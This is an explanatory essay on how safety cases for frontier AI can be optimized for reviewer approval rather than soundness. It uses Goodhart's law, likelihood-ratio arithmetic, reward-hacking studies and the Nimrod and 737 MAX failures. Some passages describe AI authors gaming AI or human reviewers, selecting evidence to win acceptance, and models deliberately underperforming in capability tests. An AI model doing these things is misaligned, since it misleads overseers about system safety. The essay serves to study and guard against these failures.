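# Optimizing safety arguments for reviewer approval instead of soundness

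## Safety cases, their reviewers, and the difference between accepted and sound

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, military equipment and, more recently, self-driving cars. A reviewer accepts or rejects the case, and a plant's license or a piece of equipment's entry into service can depend on that decision. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have begun to adopt safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

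*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to dissatisfaction with rules in industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where assurance had long meant following set rules of product design. After accidents in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment. The reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and the argument has to be about outcomes. A list of tests passed or good practices followed is not enough, because the developer must also explain why they show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

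### A small example

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI model called Larch as a web-based assistant for chemists. The danger is that someone will use Larch to make a chemical weapon. The company's top claim is that offering Larch through its website for the next twelve months, with a filter on every request, does not pose an unacceptable risk of this. The company supports this claim with three subclaims.

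| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter stops nearly all requests for help with chemical weapons. | A test in which hired attackers made 2,000 attempts and got through four times |
| Staff suspend the few accounts that get past the filter before their owners obtain anything useful. | A drill in which staff caught 19 of 20 planted accounts within an hour |
| Nobody outside the company can run a copy of Larch without the filter. | A security firm's report on its failed attempt to steal the model's files |

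The argument connecting the subclaims is that a would-be poisoner must either go through the website, facing the filter and then the staff, or get hold of a copy, which the third subclaim rules out. This assumes there is no other route, and a good reviewer would question that assumption.

Buhl and colleagues list four components of any safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the Larch case, the scope is the website, the filter and the twelve months. The objective needs more work, since "unacceptable risk" means nothing until somebody defines it. In an illustrative sketch of a frontier AI case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. A reviewer can learn very little about a probability that small from four breaches in 2,000 attempts.

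A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn a step of the argument if it held. For example, all the hired attackers wrote in English, so the filter might miss requests in other languages. If it does, the test result is still true, but the first subclaim no longer follows from it. The company can repeat the test in twenty languages or narrow the scope to a service that takes only English. It can also add a fluent paragraph about the many languages in the filter's training data without testing anything. A hurried reviewer might accept any of these replies.

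Two notations for safety cases are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation draws the case as a tree in which stated strategies break goals (the claims) into smaller goals and finally into "solutions" (the items of evidence). In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. Both notations make a missing step easier to spot, but neither helps detect a false statement.

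### Who writes the case and who accepts it

The developer normally writes the safety case because it knows the system best. An internal or external reviewer checks the case, and a decision-maker acts on it. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before licensing a company to build or operate a facility, so one body can be both reviewer and decision-maker. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. Practitioners mostly think well of the method, though there is little empirical evidence that it works. Critics say it gives false assurance because adequate cases are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate cases might sometimes pass because the review relies on judgment.

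In frontier AI, the reader of a safety case is most often the developer's own management. Buhl and colleagues outline an internal process in which one team writes the case, another evaluates it, and senior leadership decides. All of these people work for the company that wants to release the model.

Government institutes are a second group of readers, though so far they have done more to develop the method than to rule on cases. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, people whose job is to find fault with it. The red team either approves the case or returns it with feedback, and the decision-maker can do the same. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful inside companies for now, and expected that developers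 might later share them with third parties. They also conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct case for a frontier system. The open problems they listed included how to word the top claim and whether a future model might deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities. If that is still true, a reviewer who receives a complete and confident case for a highly capable model has reason to examine it more carefully.

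Outside evaluators, such as research groups and specialist firms, are a third group of reviewers. They usually read safety cases at the developer's invitation, and at least one has reviewed a case from Google DeepMind.

US states are now adding auditors, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and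 a redacted copy of the report. These protections are sensible, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit clause doesn't prevent it from switching to another the following year.

The Illinois auditor also has a narrower job than the reviewer of a safety case. Instead of a safety case, the Act requires a frontier AI framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The auditor checks that the framework covers the required topics and that the developer follows it, so a developer could pass by fully following a poor framework. Buhl and colleagues say that to count as a safety case, the argument must also justify the framework by explaining why following it keeps the risk acceptable. It is also unclear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the statute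 describes a profession that does not exist.

California is starting by establishing the auditing profession, through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and creates what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, which will assess AI systems and must be independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits after that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so this too is an audit of compliance.

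Counts of the states with such laws vary. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with an auditing framework. This seems to overstate Virginia's law, which directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a bill, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Federal law could also override the state rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft that would do so and would give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

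### Four outcomes

A safety case is sound if its evidence is true and its reasoning supports its top claim. A reviewer may accept or reject a safety case whether or not it is sound, so there are four possibilities.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound case** | The system goes into use on good grounds. | A system with a good argument behind it waits, at a cost to its developer and users. |
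| **Unsound case** | The system goes into use on grounds that do not hold. | The author has to repair the case, or the system. |

The subject here is false acceptance, the lower left cell. A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of unsound cases they accept.

A system can be safe even when its safety case is unsound. Larch's filter may work in every language, even though the company tested it only in English. A reviewer who accepts the case on that test alone then gets a safe product by luck. If the same argument is copied into the case for the next model, that model's filter may fail.

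False rejections are also usually noticed sooner than false acceptances. A developer whose sound case is rejected will complain the same day, but a false acceptance may go unnoticed for years, because the circumstances that would expose most weaknesses in a safety argument never arise. A reviewer with a hundred acceptances and no accidents may have judged well, or may have accepted weak cases for systems that nobody has yet attacked. Because acceptance is easy to count and soundness is not, anyone who needs a quick score for safety cases will be tempted to use acceptance.

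### Training on a reward

Language model developers need many scores of this kind. They first adjust a model's billions of internal values until it predicts the next word of existing text well. Then they train it on a reward. The model writes several responses to the same request, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the internal values to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. After many rounds, the model by default produces the sort of text that scored well.

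A program can often score arithmetic or computer code by checking the answer. It usually cannot do this for an essay, so developers use judges. They may ask people which of two responses is better and, because people are slow and expensive, train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the reward. Or they may give another language model a written list of criteria and have it judge the responses. With either method, the judge's mistakes become part of the reward. If the judge tends to prefer longer answers, training will make the answers longer, whether or not the extra length helps.

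Checking a safety case is much more like judging an essay than checking arithmetic, so a reviewer can accept an unsound one. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 when a reviewer accepts its case and 0 when the reviewer rejects it. Its average reward rises if it writes more sound cases that the reviewer recognizes as sound, and rises just as much if it writes more unsound cases whose flaws the reviewer misses. Because the training algorithm receives only the 1 or the 0, it can reinforce either change, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

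The same pressure can arise without training. A developer can have a model write fifty drafts and submit the one that an AI reviewer scores highest. Or the author, human or machine, can revise after each rejection until the reviewer accepts. The loop that the UK institute's staff describe works this way, with good reason, because a red team's feedback helps get real flaws fixed. But each round also shows the author which doubts this reviewer tends to raise and which it doesn't.

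Optimizing safety cases for reviewer approval is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people or models optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down once officials tried to use them to control the economy. The law describes the direction of the effect but not its size. If a reviewer accepted only sound cases, an author could optimize for that reviewer's approval indefinitely and do no harm. In practice, the damage depends on what errors the reviewer makes, how easily an author can find them, and how hard the author (or the training process) optimizes for approval.

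### Models as authors and critics

Language models can now take either side of a review. An AI author drafts the case and answers the defeaters, and is usually called an AI advocate when it defends the case before a judge. An AI critic looks for flaws and reports them to whoever decides. Using models in these roles is attractive because developers update their systems often, and each substantial update can make the old evidence out of date, while regulators have to tailor their review to each case, which takes a lot of staff time.

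Lee and colleagues propose tools for both developers and reviewers. Their "builder" would help developers assemble a safety case from risk assessments and test results, and would update it automatically with each round of design or testing. Their "validator" would help government bodies or accredited third parties check a submitted case for completeness and consistency and verify that its evidence is authentic. A language model is an obvious component for both tools, but if both use the same model or closely related ones, the validator may well miss the same flaws as the builder. A developer might also train the builder's model with the validator's verdict as the reward, since the validator responds in seconds and a regulator may take months. The builder's model would then adapt to the validator's blind spots long before any human reviewer saw the case.

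## How acceptance can rise while assurance falls

Suppose a regulator receives 100 safety cases, of which 70 are sound. Its reviewers accept 90% of the sound cases and 20% of the unsound ones. The developers then rewrite the cases to suit the reviewers' tastes, without changing the systems or the evidence. Now the reviewers accept 98% of the sound cases and 80% of the unsound ones.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
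|---|---|---|
| Sound cases accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 68.6 |
| Unsound cases accepted, out of 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All cases accepted, out of 100 | 69 | 92.6 |
| Share of accepted cases that are sound | 91% | 74% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Before review, a case from this batch has a 70% chance of being sound. Acceptance raised that chance to 91% before the tuning, but raises it only to 74% afterward, so the review is hardly worth doing. Yet the developers would seem to have improved enormously to anyone who looked only at the number of acceptances.

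Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the loss comes from. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds that a case from this batch is sound are 70 to 30, or 2.33. To update them after an acceptance, multiply by the likelihood ratio of acceptance, which is the rate at which reviewers accept sound cases divided by the rate at which they accept unsound ones:

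- Before tuning: 2.33 × (0.90 / 0.20) = 2.33 × 4.5 = 10.5, which is a 91% chance.
- After tuning: 2.33 × (0.98 / 0.80) = 2.33 × 1.225 = 2.86, which is a 74% chance.

Doctors judge diagnostic tests by the same ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye specialists by Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), gives a scale on which a result with a ratio between 2 and 5 makes disease a little more likely, and one between 1 and 2 makes a minimal difference. By that scale, the reviewers in this example were not very good before the tuning and were nearly useless after it. The ratio does not depend on how many of the submitted cases are sound, so it applies to other batches better than the 91% does. If only 10 of the 100 cases had been sound, an accepted case would have had a 33% chance of being sound before the tuning and a 12% chance after it.

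A manager who audits the rejections would miss the problem, because they are at least as well founded after the tuning as before. Before the tuning, 24 of the 31 cases the reviewers rejected were unsound, or 77%. Afterward they reject only about seven cases, and 81% of those are unsound.

If two reviewers miss flaws independently, their ratios multiply, and two acceptances leave a 98% chance that an untuned case is sound but only a 78% chance for a tuned one. Reviewers with the same training, or two copies of one AI model, share blind spots, so acceptance by both will give less assurance than these figures.

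### How approval becomes the target

An organization can tune its safety cases to reviewers by training a model on their verdicts, picking the best of many drafts, or revising in response to comments. It can also copy templates from cases that passed or promote the teams whose cases pass.

Training is the most direct way to optimize for a reviewer's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdict as the reward. The reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on question answering and programming, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that human judges are vulnerable too.

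In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, with the author revising 23 college application essays over five rounds in response to the judge's comments. Human graders scored the versions by the same rubric. The AI judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. But another copy of the judge, which read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also shrank when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, and the effect was weaker with the more capable GPT-4. If human reviewers of safety cases behave similarly, a reviewer who has helped revise a case through five rounds is the wrong person to give the final verdict.

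Templates and promotions have the same effect more slowly and without AI. A consultancy keeps the safety cases that reviewers accepted and uses them as templates for the next one. A company promotes the engineers whose cases pass at the first attempt, and a few years later they are training new staff. Each step looks like good management, but together they select for whatever reviewers happened to accept.

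### Sixteen drafts of one case

The effect of picking the best of many drafts is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the company behind Larch, the chemistry assistant, has a model write 16 drafts of Larch's safety case and submits the one that an AI reviewer scores highest. Suppose also that the score is the sum of soundness and presentation. Soundness here means the degree to which the draft's evidence supports its claim. Presentation is everything else that affects the score, such as fluency, layout and a confident tone.

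Redrafting the safety argument doesn't change the system. Four of the 2,000 attacks got past Larch's filter, regardless of how the company describes them. Soundness can still vary a little between drafts, because one may limit the top claim to requests in English while another overstates it. So suppose that soundness and presentation are independent and normally distributed across drafts, with variances of 0.1 and 1 respectively.

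The score then has a variance of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 1.85 more than a typical one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule that each part's share of such a gain is proportional to its variance.

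- Soundness: 1.85 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.17
- Presentation: 1.85 × 1 / 1.1 = 1.68

About 91% of the gain comes from presentation, and writing more drafts does not change that proportion. With 1,000 drafts, the company would gain 0.31 in soundness and 3.1 in presentation.

How much of the gain is real depends on how the candidates differ. If the 16 cases described 16 different filters, each with its own tests, soundness might vary as much as presentation. Half of the gain would then be real, and picking the highest-scoring case would be a sensible way to choose a filter.

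Repeated tries can also produce a jump like the one in the opening example, from accepting 20% of unsound cases to accepting 80%. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in any one draft, independently of the others. The chance of missing it in at least one of seven drafts is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. In practice, a reviewer who notices a flaw in one draft will probably notice it in the next. The author would therefore need more than seven drafts, but an author with access to an AI reviewer can try thousands.

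The normal distribution may also make selection look too harmless. In the calculation above, picking the top draft wastes effort but still improves soundness slightly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed. The result changes if the measure's errors have a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme merit. If those errors follow a power law, the highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse on the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range from a benign regime, where optimization stays useful, through a weak one, where it becomes useless, to a strong one, where it does harm. A review would have heavy-tailed errors if a draft occasionally contained something that greatly raised its score regardless of the rest of its content,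 such as a phrase that an AI reviewer greatly overrates. Given enough drafts, the one selected will contain something of this kind.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. The 16 drafts illustrate regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. This affects every inexact measure, but it is the easiest of the four to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone and recommends correcting it with Bayes' rule. A reviewer who knew the two variances in the Larch example would attribute only one eleventh of any surplus score to soundness.

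In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a measure into a range where it no longer tracks the quality it stood for. When engineers wrote hazard lists by hand, a long list usually meant that they had looked hard for hazards. A model can list 400 hazards in a few minutes, so the length of its list is not evidence that anyone looked for them.

Something similar seems to have happened in scientific publishing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to detect AI assistance in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among recent papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning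 conference showed the same reversal. The study is correlational, and the software checked only each paper's abstract. Even so, safety reviewers should probably not treat elaborate prose as a sign of care.

Copying templates is an example of causal Goodhart, in which an intervention changes the measure without the usual change in the goal. Suppose the safety cases that passed usually had a frank section on remaining doubts, which impressed reviewers. Careful teams wrote this section because they had found doubts to report, and their care also made their cases sound. Once a template supplies the section to every team, it no longer distinguishes the careful ones. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, listed "compliance-only exercises" among the faults of the military's safety cases.

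Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Promoting teams for accepted cases invites a similar response. A team at Larch's company might hire attackers who write only in English because it suspects that attacks in other languages would succeed. *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, an essay on what AI developers should publish, predicts that an emphasis on safety cases will make developers' employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. An AI author that understood its reviewers well could also select evidence that favors acceptance. Discounting the score, the remedy for regressional Goodhart, does little against an author who knows about the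 discount and can choose what the reviewer sees.

### Over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained proxy models to predict its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score. The answers were to everyday instructions, but the parallel with safety cases is close because the proxy corresponds to the reviewer and the gold score to soundness.

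As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For the best of n drafts, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 16 drafts correspond to a d of about 1.35. The gold score R followed a different formula for each method:

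- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the reward: R = d(α − β ln d)

α represents the initial benefit of optimization, and β the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normal errors would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a better reviewer postpones the decline.

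Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but a developer who optimizes against a reviewer sees only the reviewer's score, which keeps rising after soundness has begun to fall. The exact formulas are now mostly of historical interest because they describe GPT-3 models, which the researchers considered too weak to use adversarial strategies. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that could manipulate the proxy.

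The decline has been hard to prevent. It also occurs when developers train a model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these models too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Removing one known bias from a safety reviewer could likewise fail to stop assurance from falling.

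The real gain from optimizing against a proxy also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization brings no more real gain. They proved this for a simplified model, a choice among normally distributed options, which resembles the 16 drafts. They then tested how the gain depends on M, using a large gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments, again on ordinary prompts. More data raises the limit very slowly, since going from 600 judgments to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%. A regulator may have ruled on only a few dozen safety cases. A developer that trained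 a proxy on those verdicts alone could optimize against it only a little before the real gains ran out.

### When higher acceptance is deserved

Developers can fairly object that reviewers reject some sound cases because poor writing hides their merits, so a model that writes clearly may deserve its extra acceptances. Even in the opening example, the tuning led reviewers to accept five or six more sound cases.

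Better writing can raise acceptance even when the research is unchanged. *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students, improving the language and leaving the research alone. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and no one saw both versions of a paper. They were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference. The experiment had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so it can't show whether the editing helped the economists recognize good research or won undeserved credit for weak research. The economists also spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, so polish may matter less to a safety reviewer who has several weeks.

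Measuring the acceptance rates of sound and unsound cases separately shows whether a rise in acceptance is deserved. If clear writing reveals merit, reviewers will accept more of the sound cases but no more of the unsound ones, and may accept fewer of those because clear writing also exposes gaps. If the tuning had moved the acceptance rates to 98% for sound cases and 15% for unsound ones, total acceptances would have risen from 69 to 73, and the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 6.5. A rise to 93 acceptances cannot be deserved, because only 70 of the cases are sound.

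Misinformation researchers have had the same problem in reverse. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks behind fake news, and early studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterward. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated one of these studies with more true posts. The game reduced belief in true posts as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones, so it had mostly made players more suspicious in general. Tuned safety cases could make reviewers more trusting in general, which would look like an improvement in a study that used only sound cases.

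Receiver operating characteristic analysis separates the two effects. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) applied it to 150 Indian players, who rated the reliability of each headline on a seven-point scale. For every possible cutoff on that scale, the researchers plotted the share of true headlines rated above it against the share of false ones. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly distinguishing true headlines from false ones. Playing the game did not significantly change this area.

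A regulator could test its reviewers in the same way, by having them rate their confidence in plain and polished versions of the same cases, with no reviewer seeing both versions of one case. The area under the curve will grow if polish helps reviewers tell sound cases from unsound ones, but stay the same if it only makes them accept more of both. In the opening example, the reviewers became more lenient and also worse at telling the cases apart. Under the usual assumption that ratings are normally distributed, reviewers who had only become more lenient would have accepted 99.8% of sound cases when accepting 80% of unsound ones.

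Leniency alone would still have reduced the likelihood ratio of acceptance to 1.25. The ratio is therefore the measure to use when deciding whether to trust an accepted case, while the area under the curve measures whether the writing helped reviewers distinguish sound cases from unsound ones. Both measurements require some cases that the regulator already knows are unsound, which it can create by planting flaws.

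## Safety documents written to pass: the record in aviation and defence

Accident inquiries are another source of safety cases that a regulator knows to be unsound. The best-known example comes from the loss of Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, devotes several chapters to the aircraft's safety case.

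The fuel most likely overflowed through a valve during refueling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped into an equipment bay and touched a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the British military regulator's guidance, notes that the valve and the duct were working as designed, and that quite possibly nothing had failed. The danger came from the design. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969 and permanent refueling equipment in about 1989, and together they could bring fuel to a source of ignition. Looking for broken parts would not have revealed this, but a safety case is supposed to, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss.

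### How the Nimrod case passed

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. Its customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published by the London Review of Books.

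When BAE handed over its part of the Nimrod safety case in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

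The project team then had to rate the remaining hazards, and it rated the duct "Tolerable". The ratings filled a gap in the record, but Haddon-Cave judged their basis manifestly inadequate.

The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that bear on the fire.

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system. | It had neither detection nor suppression. |
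| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

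Finding these errors required no training in safety arguments. Someone could have looked inside the bay or asked a pilot about the duct, and simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the leak rate. If that rate applied to the aircraft as a whole, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying around the clock. But the air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

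Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer who already believes the conclusion will accept sound and unsound cases alike, so the reviewer's acceptance is little evidence that a case is sound. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft lacked the permanent refueling equipment for roughly the first 20 of those years, and the RAF began to fly the fleet much harder in the late 1990s. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

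The project team was also under pressure to save money. The Ministry's logistics organization had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, as Haddon-Cave describes in the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The safety case, by contrast, only had to be finished. A former senior officer told him that airworthiness had once come first, but "By 2004, you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. In 1998, an internal review team had warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials dismissed its concerns as crew-room comment. Haddon-Cave thought the cuts partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them.

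BAE responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel is fair. But the safety case was unsound whatever the source, because the bay had no fire suppression.

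### Risk cases instead of safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used, but he wanted the military to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Each aircraft type would have one concise document, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by a single register of risks. He summed up the style he wanted with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

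Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming the safety case a "risk case". The Ministry's standard defined a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". He proposed replacing this with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". His definition makes reporting unsolved problems the author's task, whereas under the old one it seems like failure. Some writers on frontier AI now favor risk reports for similar reasons.

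Renaming the document a "risk case" would not have been enough, because a careless team could still write "Tolerable" in it. In-house authorship brings in people who know the aircraft, but it can also bring authors and reviewers closer together, especially as Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case.

The Ministry kept the old name and almost the same definition. The Military Aviation Authority reports that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. Such complaints predated the Nimrod case. In 2001, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash heard that railway companies relied on outside consultants and that auditors concentrated on following paper trails. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

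### The Boeing 737 MAX

American regulators approve airliners without requiring a safety case, a single document that argues the whole aircraft is safe in use. Instead, the manufacturer submits compliance documents, which show that the design meets each requirement, and system safety assessments, which analyze how a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how bad the result would be. The Military Aviation Authority says that civil aviation can rely on separate arguments from manufacturers, maintenance organizations and airlines because airliners operate in stable, well-understood conditions.

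The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that MCAS pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

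The FAA asked an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel published its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, in October 2019. The panel wrote that the certification documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted in Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). A reviewer could therefore approve each part without seeing what the parts would do together.

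The FAA was poorly placed to notice the omission. The panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The agency knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the system, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It had also assigned too few specialists. Some Boeing employees had FAA authority to approve design changes, and the panel found signs that the company had put "undue pressures" on them, according to Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

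In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives published a 238-page investigation that faulted Boeing's assumptions about MCAS and about how quickly pilots would respond, Business Jet Traveler reports. Such assumptions can decide the outcome of a safety assessment. Assessors who assume that a pilot will recognize and correct a fault in seconds will see it as minor. But if some pilots take much longer, the same fault can bring down the aircraft, and the design needs more protection.

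The committee also blamed "a lack of transparency" by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it came from one party, but the international panel had already criticized both the information Boeing supplied and the FAA's oversight.

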